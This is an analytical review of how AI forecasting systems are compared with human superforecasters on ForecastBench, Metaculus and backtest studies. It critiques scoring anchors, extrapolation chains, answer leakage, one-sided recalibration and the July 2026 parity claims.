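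Rounds also differ in the share of market questions that are already nearly settled. Suppose that the market price has an average Brier score of 0.01 on nearly settled questions and 0.14 on the rest. If the share of nearly settled questions falls from 65% to 50%, the market's overall average rises from 0.056 to 0.075, about a third higher, although it forecasts each kind of question as well as before.

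Finally, developers can learn the question templates. ForecastBench publishes resolved forecasts, starting 14 days after each round. A developer can use them to work out how often, for example, the number of riots in a country exceeds its recent average, and then adjust a system to match. Good Judgment says the test was blind for the superforecasters but is an open-book exercise for AI teams. Learning the templates is legitimate and would help someone who needs forecasts of those same data series, but it makes a high score weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions.

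Developers can also enter many systems, which gives them many chances at a lucky result, while the superforecasters had one attempt. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists repeated attempts among the concerns people raised about the benchmark.

### Comparing through older models

Only language models available in mid-2024 answered the same questions at the same time as the superforecasters. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 against the superforecasters' 0.096. ForecastBench compares later models with the superforecasters on dataset questions by using models that took part in both earlier and later rounds. Bastani and colleagues describe the comparison with GPT-4.5 as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

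A long chain can add a lot of random error. Four steps with a standard error of 0.010 each have a combined standard error of 0.020, which is as large as the gap Bastani and colleagues reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. The error of each step is probably smaller than 0.010 because many models connect the same rounds, but it still accumulates.

Errors from outdated links are a bigger problem because they all favour newer models. If ageing adds 0.003 at each of four steps, the newest model looks 0.012 better than it is. Dataset questions limit the problem because they include the latest value of the data series, so even an old model has some current information. ForecastBench's one-year cut-off for linking models also helps, but the chain then needs more steps to cover the same number of years.

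On market questions, the Tournament board uses the market price as the link, so there is no chain of models. But the market may change. If traders now use AI and set more accurate prices than in 2024, beating the market by 0.017 takes more skill than it did then, and the adjustment would understate how good newer models are.

### The Brier Index and its moving anchor

Since March 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard has shown its results on the Brier Index:

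Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index because people find squared probabilities hard to interpret. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would have an index of 70.6. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of only 51.

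The index is not a proper score, because on a single question with no difficulty adjustment it equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The earlier die example showed that forecasters can gain under such a rule by exaggerating. This incentive nearly disappears over many independent questions, but only because ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root. If it took the root on each question first, forecasters could gain by exaggerating no matter how many questions there were.

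A bigger problem for comparisons over time is the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back to every adjusted score. This average anchors the scale and changes as new questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The anchor rose by 36.9% over that period. Before ForecastBench adds the anchor, the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, meaning they beat the market price by 0.0173. Dominus treats this score as fixed over the period because only one more of their questions resolved.

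| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score, before the anchor | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| **Superforecasters' index** | **80.3** | **75.6** |
| Index of the due-date market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Index of the leading AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The anchor can't change the ranking, so the AI system that overtook the superforecasters must have had a better adjusted score. Most of the improvement in the leading AI system's score does not show up in the index. The leading AI index rose by only 0.8 points, but converting both figures back shows that the April leader was 0.002 worse than the market price and the August leader was 0.022 better.

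A changing anchor also distorts statements about relative error. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's anchor, the same two adjusted scores would have given a difference of 33%.

Even plain adjusted Brier scores are hard to compare across dates. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the superforecasters' published overall score worsened from 0.081 to 0.086, and the leading AI score worsened from 0.101 to 0.103. The gap between them narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017, although the AI score alone would suggest only that the best systems had got slightly worse.

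Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score without the anchor. ForecastBench could also fix the anchor at its value on a chosen date. Either change would make results comparable over time, though a score of −0.0173 is harder to explain to the public than an index of 75.6.

### Projected dates of parity

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute estimated when models would match superforecasters by drawing a straight line through the best models' scores over time and extending it to the superforecasters' score.

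| Published | Measure | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score, market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 |
| October 2025 | Brier score, dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 |
| October 2025 | Brier score, overall | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| By March 2026 | Brier score, overall | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
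| March 2026 | Brier Index, overall | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The October 2025 projections put overall parity with superforecasters later than parity on either dataset questions or market questions, the two kinds that make up the overall score. This is probably because different models led on each kind, with OpenAI's o3 ahead on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 ahead on market questions. Models can reach parity on each kind separately without any one model matching the superforecasters on both.

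The market projection was especially uncertain. Its interval started seven months before Bastani and colleagues published it, and its trend included models that copied market prices. The best market scores were improving by 0.015 a year on the Tournament board, where models could see those prices, and by 0.036 a year on the Baseline board, where they couldn't.

The overall projected date moved from November 2026 to March 2027 as new data arrived. The further move to May came entirely from switching to the Brier Index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Suppose the best model's Brier score improves steadily from 0.135 to 0.119 to 0.103 over two years. At 0.016 a year, it will reach the superforecasters' 0.086 in about 13 months. On the index, the same three scores are 63.3, 65.5 and 67.9, and the target is 70.7. A straight line fitted to these values takes about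 14 months to reach the target, because it doesn't account for the faster rise in the second year. Kučinskas and colleagues say there is no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on either scale, so neither date is more trustworthy.

The published intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility that progress stops being linear or that there are errors in the chain of older models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that models had probably reached parity, earlier than any of its overall projections but within all three intervals.

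### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to ask people again. In the same July post, the institute acknowledged that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, without describing its design. It is unclear whether that round has taken place. On 19 November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still linked to the July results after talking to people at the institute. Good Judgment warns that repeating the 2024 format would only delay the problem. It would prefer a continuing competition with regular updates, a mix of question formats and horizons, and topics chosen by decision-makers.

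Detecting small differences would require a much larger round than the one in 2024. Dominus's margin of error for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If the gap between superforecasters and a model varies as much, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01 requires about 330 resolved market questions. Only 57 of the 90 market questions from 2024 had resolved after two years, so the organisers would have to ask about 520 for 330 to resolve in the same time. With eight forecasters per question, that is more than 4,000 answers, compared with about 1,600 in the whole 2024 round. Choosing questions with short deadlines would reduce these numbers, but the result would then apply only to short-term forecasting.

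Metaculus keeps its human benchmark current by hiring Pros for each new comparison, but this limits the benchmark to about 100 questions, all of them short-term.

A new superforecaster round would also test the difficulty adjustment. If current models answered the same questions, the institute could compare the gap it measured with the gap it had extrapolated from 2024. Superforecasters may now use AI, which could cause a mismatch even if the adjustment worked. The organisers would need to record who used AI, or have some people forecast without it.

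Repeating the same types of question keeps the test's content more consistent and takes little work, since ForecastBench already generates dataset questions from templates. But each repetition gives developers more data to learn from. The institute plans to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026, which should reduce that advantage but will make new scores harder to compare with old ones. It also plans to add quantile questions, in which forecasters give a number that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. The 2024 superforecasters answered only yes/no questions, so the quantile questions will need a new human benchmark.

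Old models are inexpensive to keep running as links, and models whose weights anyone can download work best because their developers can't withdraw them. These models still go out of date. A simple forecasting rule avoids that problem, but it is useful as a link only if it scores worse on hard questions than on easy ones. A rule that always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so its scores don't measure difficulty. A rule based on how often similar events happened in the past would work better.

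Reporting results by time horizon would let readers compare new models' 30-day forecasts with the superforecasters' 30-day forecasts. However, dividing the superforecasters' 521 dataset results among five horizons leaves about 104 for each, which would make the margins of error about 2.2 times as wide if the results were independent. A new model would also have no one-year results until a year after its first forecasts, by which time its developer might well have replaced it.

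## Studies that claim models have matched human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement is the best-known claim that models have caught up with elite forecasters. It depends on the superforecaster answers from 2024. Several earlier studies had compared models with people, each in a different way.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of twelve models with a crowd on Metaculus. The same year, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made the bolder claim that models forecast better than people, in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Alur and colleagues then reported that the AIA Forecaster, their system at Bridgewater, matched superforecasters. But *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) concluded that even OpenAI's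 o3 model was far behind the experts Metaculus pays.

Three of the four studies were backtests, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to hide from it everything published after a chosen date.

| Study | Questions scored | Type of test | Human side | Models' Brier score | Humans' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31, all shared | Live | Public crowd | 0.20 | 0.19 |
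| Phan and colleagues | 177, all shared | Backtest | Public crowd | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |
| Alur and colleagues | 498, all shared | Backtest | Superforecaster median | 0.1076 | 0.1110 |
| Lu | 334 for the model, 157 for the experts | Backtest | Ten paid experts | 0.1352 | 0.0225 |

### Thirty-one questions and a wide margin

Schoenegger and colleagues asked about events that had not happened yet, so the answers could not leak. They took 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked every model each question three times within 48 hours of the question opening, and recorded the human median at about the same time.

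The two crowds scored 0.20 and 0.19, and the p-value for the difference was 0.85. With so few questions, we can learn little from this. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of 0.040, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from the models being better by about 0.07 to being worse by about 0.09. The researchers would have needed about 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02. They could have used fewer if they had calculated the difference on each question, but their test treats the two crowds as if they had answered separate sets of questions.

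They also ran an equivalence test, which the crowds passed with a margin of 0.081. The margin is half a standard deviation, which by convention is a medium-sized effect. Noisier scores therefore widen both the margin and the confidence interval, and noise never makes the test harder to pass. The best models on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year in 2025, so a margin of 0.081 equals about five years of progress at that rate. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is wide and that they hadn't planned the test before seeing the data.

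Later papers tend to repeat the result without these warnings. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* describes the models as "statistically indistinguishable from a human crowd of 925 forecasters". But 925 is the number of people who made at least one forecast in the whole tournament, and the researchers recorded the crowd forecast in each question's first days, when many of them may not have answered yet. On 15 of the 31 questions, Metaculus had not shown participants the crowd's forecast by then.

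Models also skipped questions, and 109 of the 1,116 planned forecasts are missing. Some are missing because of technical faults, but two models refused to answer certain questions, probably because of their developers' content rules. The median forecast for each question was calculated from the models that answered it.

GPT-4 alone also did better than the crowd of models it was part of, scoring 0.15, though with 31 questions that could be luck. The models as a group leaned towards Yes, with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened.

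In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the human median and could revise their forecasts. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's forecast with the human median did better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, so the models made less effective use of the human forecasts than averaging did.

### How a backtest gives away answers

A backtest produces a result immediately, while a live test can take months. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak to the model in a backtest.

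Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest built from resolved questions in 2025 could include this one only if the answer was No. A model given the year of the test can infer this without forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% in another dataset, had resolved early in this way. If a model typically scores 0.15 and the clue reveals the answers to 3.8% of the questions, its average improves by about 0.006. The real effect is probably smaller, because the model may not use the clue. But Phan and colleagues and Alur and colleagues both reported leads smaller than 0.006.

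Search tools can leak answers too. Web pages change after their publication date, and search engines often get that date wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

Search results can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

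Removing every page that contains later information doesn't fully solve the problem. Such a page may have pointed towards the wrong answer before its author updated it, and people forecasting at the time would have read that version. Deleting the page spares the model misleading evidence that human forecasters had to deal with.

A model's training data may also cover events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally answered that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They caution that this could have been a guess, because October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because its training data can't include events after its release.

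Lu's study allows a rough check on date filters. For the main set of 334 questions, Lu collected news afterwards and relied on a date filter. For another 130 questions, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, so it couldn't contain the outcome. If the filter had let many answers through, o3 should have scored much better on the first set, but it scored 0.1352 on the first and 0.1375 on the second. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.036, so a moderate leak could have gone unnoticed. Lu's news service also supplied summaries of a few sentences, which may leak less than the ordinary web searches that Paleka and colleagues tried.

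### Recalibrating only one side

Phan and colleagues' 0.0934 is not what their system originally scored. Its own forecasts, made with GPT-4o and a news search, scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The researchers then recalibrated them with a method called Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log odds of every forecast by a constant *c*:

ln(new / (1 − new)) = *c* × ln(old / (1 − old))

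If *c* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With *c* = 1.73, for example, 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. This helps a forecaster who is usually on the right side of 50% but too cautious.

A developer can reasonably build recalibration into a forecasting system. But a crowd's median forecast can also be too cautious, and Phan and colleagues didn't recalibrate it. Recalibration improved their system's score by 0.0065, more than three times its final lead of 0.0018 over the crowd, so the comparison doesn't show that the system would beat a recalibrated crowd.

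The lead is also too small to measure with 177 questions. On ForecastBench, the difference between the superforecasters' score and the market's on each question has a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the difference between the system and the crowd varied by a similar amount, its average over 177 questions would have a standard error of 0.0049, and neither the lead of 0.0018 nor the original deficit of 0.0047 would be statistically significant.

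In September 2024, shortly after the report appeared, Halawi tested the system on different questions, and the result did not replicate. Halawi described the test only in a social media thread, so it deserves less weight than a full study. Still, leakage would explain the failure. Critics pointed to confusion over GPT-4o's training cutoff and to unreliable article dates in Google's index. The system discarded articles that obviously contained later information, but Paleka and colleagues note that such filters miss some. The report was also hard for outsiders to check because it was only four pages long.

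### Level with superforecasters in a backtest

Alur and colleagues ran a much more careful backtest, using questions that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024. In their system, ten agents search for news and forecast separately. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the agents, runs further searches to resolve them, and revises the forecast if it is confident that the change improves it. The final step is Platt scaling.

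| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten agents | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor's revisions | 0.1125 |
| Recalibrated, with *c* fitted to Halawi and colleagues' older questions | 0.1104 |
| Recalibrated, with *c* fixed at √3 (the published result) | 0.1076 |
| Superforecaster median, not recalibrated | 0.1110 |

As in Phan and colleagues' study, the lead appears only after recalibration. However, Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the test questions. Their system also stayed ahead when they recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts with the value of *c* that gave the superforecasters their best score. Its lead must then have been smaller than 0.0034, because that value can only improve the superforecasters' score.

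The system's lead also depends on the mix of questions. On the 76 market questions, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, scoring 0.0740 against the system's 0.0753, and the system got that close only when it was given the market price. Its overall lead came from dataset questions, which made up about 85% of the test. If the two kinds counted equally, as they do on ForecastBench's leaderboard, the system's lead would be about 0.0015.

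The test provides less evidence than 498 independent questions would. The superforecasters answered a set of only 200 questions, and many of the 498 are the same dataset question with a different deadline. If the 498 provided as much evidence as 200 independent questions, and the spread were again 0.065, the standard error would be 0.0046, larger than the lead.

Alur and colleagues also report a lead on an updated set of 602 questions, with a score of 0.1099 against 0.1152. This isn't a separate test, because the superforecasters had forecast only once. The update added 104 questions, the same number as the one-year dataset forecasts that came due in July 2025.

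Some of the market questions may not have had an answer yet. In August 2026, Dominus counted only 57 resolved market questions from the superforecaster round, so at least 19 of the 76 had probably not resolved a year earlier. If so, Alur and colleagues presumably relied on ForecastBench's provisional scores, which measure closeness to the latest crowd forecast rather than accuracy.

To check for leakage, they had a language model flag search results that contained information from after the cutoff. They then reviewed 502 results by hand and found that the model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. They estimate that 1.65% of all search results leaked something. The share of questions affected could be much higher, because the system searches many times per question. If each of the ten agents searched three times and leaks occurred at random, about 39% of questions would have at least one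 leak, although leaks are probably concentrated in fewer questions.

Leaked answers to just 3% of the questions would improve the system's score by about 0.0034, which is enough to produce its lead. Alur and colleagues tested whether leaks explained the lead by removing every flagged result, which made the score worse by only 0.0002. When they instead assumed a 50% forecast on every question with five or more flags, the score got worse by 0.0007. The leaks they detected therefore don't explain the lead, but neither test covers leaks they missed.

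Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on prediction markets in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always forecasting 50%. They acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell whether the system forecasts better than the market. No superforecasters took part, and all the markets closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, so the test covers only very short-term questions. The result still makes it unlikely that the system's skill in the backtest came mostly from leaks.

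### A median compared with a mean

Lu, by contrast, concludes that experts forecast far better than o3, but it compares the experts' median score with o3's mean score. It gives the scores as 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for o3, which would make the experts' average squared error one-sixth of o3's if both were means. Lu's table of expert results lists 0.0225 as their median score over 157 questions and 0.1573 as their mean. Lu labels o3's score "median" only because it uses the median of o3's five forecasts on each question. It then averages the resulting scores over all the questions.

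A forecaster's median Brier score is usually far better than the mean, because most forecasts are roughly right and a few are badly wrong. Suppose a calibrated forecaster always gives the more likely outcome an 85% chance. They score 0.0225 on 85% of the questions and 0.7225 on the rest, so their median is 0.0225 and their mean is 0.1275.

A careful reader could have caught the mistake from the standard error, which Lu reports as 0.0189. Brier scores lie between 0 and 1, so if 157 of them average 0.0225, their standard error can't exceed about 0.012.

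| Question set | Experts' mean score | o3's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Main set (experts 157 questions, o3 334) | 0.1573 | 0.1352 |
| Later set (experts 41 questions, o3 130) | 0.1222 | 0.1375 |

o3 has the better mean score on the main set, and the experts have the better one on the later set. Neither gap is much larger than one standard error. o3 and the experts also answered different numbers of questions, and Lu doesn't report o3's score on the 157 that the experts answered, which would have allowed a proper comparison.

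Lu also writes that frontier models "ostensibly surpass the human crowd". This claim compares o3's score with the crowd's 0.149 in Halawi and colleagues' study, which used different questions. Lu acknowledges that such scores are not directly comparable. The models' scores don't all cover the same questions either, because two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wouldn't answer nine questions about China and Taiwan.

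The experts were probably better than o3 in 2025, but the evidence comes from elsewhere. The Pros led the best bots by 20 points in Metaculus's live comparison for April–June 2025, when o3 was already available.

### The July 2026 announcement

On ForecastBench, models forecast live and have to answer every question, which avoids both leakage and selective answering. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' overall lead at 0.017 and projected parity on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August. Models reached parity slightly sooner on both. The institute reports that they matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Dominus found that a system first overtook superforecasters on the published market scores on 29 June.

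In early July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* drew wide attention to the subject. Despite its title, the blog post projected that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale of forecasting skill, compared with 36 for the Pros. It reached that figure by extending a trend line to July, then adding nine months of progress to account for specialised forecasting systems.

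The institute responded on 16 July with its own results, announcing that several systems, led by one from Cassi AI, had likely matched superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and filters what it finds. Several models then forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The institute's evidence for overall parity consists of one-sided p-values for the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Each p-value implies the size of the observed gap relative to its standard error.

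| System | One-sided p-value | Implied gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.15 and 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

The evidence for parity is stronger for Cassi's system than for the others, whose gaps were about as large as their standard errors. But even Cassi's high p-value can't establish parity, and the institute doesn't state a margin for an equivalence test.

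The announcement also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, the first time the institute had seen this. An anonymous entry also ranked above the median. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up data and working out how often something has happened before, which suits language models.

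Dominus's August figures leave that market ranking uncertain. Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, which puts the system ahead by 0.0047. The two sides answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.012. The 95% interval extends from a superforecaster lead of 0.020 to a system lead of 0.029. To establish parity, an evaluator would have to treat a difference of nearly 0.03 as negligible, though that is larger than either side's lead over the market.

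That interval doesn't include any error in the difficulty adjustment. Different time horizons may also affect the comparison. Judging by its name, Cassi's entry dates from 10 May 2026, so by mid-August it could have been scored only on questions that resolved within about three months, while the superforecasters' market questions had two years to resolve. Subtracting the market's score corrects for this only if neither side's advantage over the market depends on how far ahead it is forecasting.

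Rankings on the board can also reward gambling, as Paleka and colleagues warn. Suppose 20 questions all depend on one election, which is a toss-up. A forecaster who says 50% on each will average 0.25. One who bets on a candidate, answering every question with 90% or 10% accordingly, will average 0.01 if that candidate wins and 0.81 if not. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but they have a 50% chance of finishing far ahead. With hundreds of entries, some gambles will succeed. There is no evidence that Cassi did this, but the possibility is a reason to check whether a leading system stays ahead on later questions.

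The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It describes the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". Its analysis of how stable the rankings are supports this caution. According to Dominus, only about 70% of the forecasters in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there.

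The announcement's claim about dataset questions is stronger. On these questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and the institute expects many of them to keep that lead. Several Google DeepMind entries lost their leads in the spring, but it is less likely that all 17 will lose theirs, unless they share an advantage on short-term questions that disappears on longer-term ones.

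### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, had already answered the Astral Codex Ten post. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch pointed out that the superforecasters' answers were two years old and that today's models face completely different questions. Good Judgment repeated this in its 24 July reply to the institute and added that the superforecasters had not worked in their usual way.

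These objections are correct, and the institute accepts the one about the age of the data. The institute's post on the subject has a section on the caveats, although Good Judgment complains that they were buried deep in a social media thread.

Good Judgment also says that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or are "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Dominus's later analysis partly answers this. A system that copied the price in its instructions would have trailed the market by about 0.008, while Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022, so it either added something to that price or was lucky. It could still have relied on other people's forecasts, such as a better price for the same event on another site. Cassi could settle this by publishing results with access to prediction markets blocked, as Alur and colleagues did.

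Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are really dataset questions, because sports databases can resolve them. One example is whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. But how a question is resolved doesn't determine how much judgement it takes to forecast. The objection is more convincing as a point about relevance, because Good Judgment's clients mostly ask about new political situations and emerging risks, and a high score on football questions is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast those.

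Good Judgment's preferred evidence is the *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions, and cites September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 compared with the superforecasters' zero, a tiny difference on a single question. The *Financial Times* test was also a backtest, and it covered only about 14 decisions, because it started in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year.

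Finally, Good Judgment cites Metaculus's finding that Pros had led bots "by a large margin" in all its quarterly competitions. That finding covered the results available in July 2026, the newest of which were a year old. In September, Wilson published the spring results, in which the Pros' lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. Good Judgment was right to prefer a comparison with fresh human forecasts, but the new results from that comparison supported the institute's view that the gap was nearly gone.

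### Claims since July

In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 considered them close. On 20 August, with the summer Metaculus Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points; the best person had 621. Part of that lead may come from answering more questions and answering them sooner, as in earlier Cups.

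In November, Alexander went further and wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions", based on ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Alexander adds that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. "Equal" is a reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence, at least for teams of bots on short-term questions. The evidence for "beat" is weaker. It is mainly Cup standings and Cassi's small lead on market questions, and Pros took the top four individual places in Metaculus's summer comparison.

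Alexander is right to limit the claim to traditional questions. Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on these. Experts who spoke to Alexander were working on a new test, and they thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

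Human and model forecasters can also be equally accurate because they make the same mistake. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did so within months. A 5% forecast scores 0.90 on that question, which is very poor, but a person and a model who both gave it would get the same score.

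The institute appears not to have published any results from its promised autumn 2026 superforecaster round by early December.
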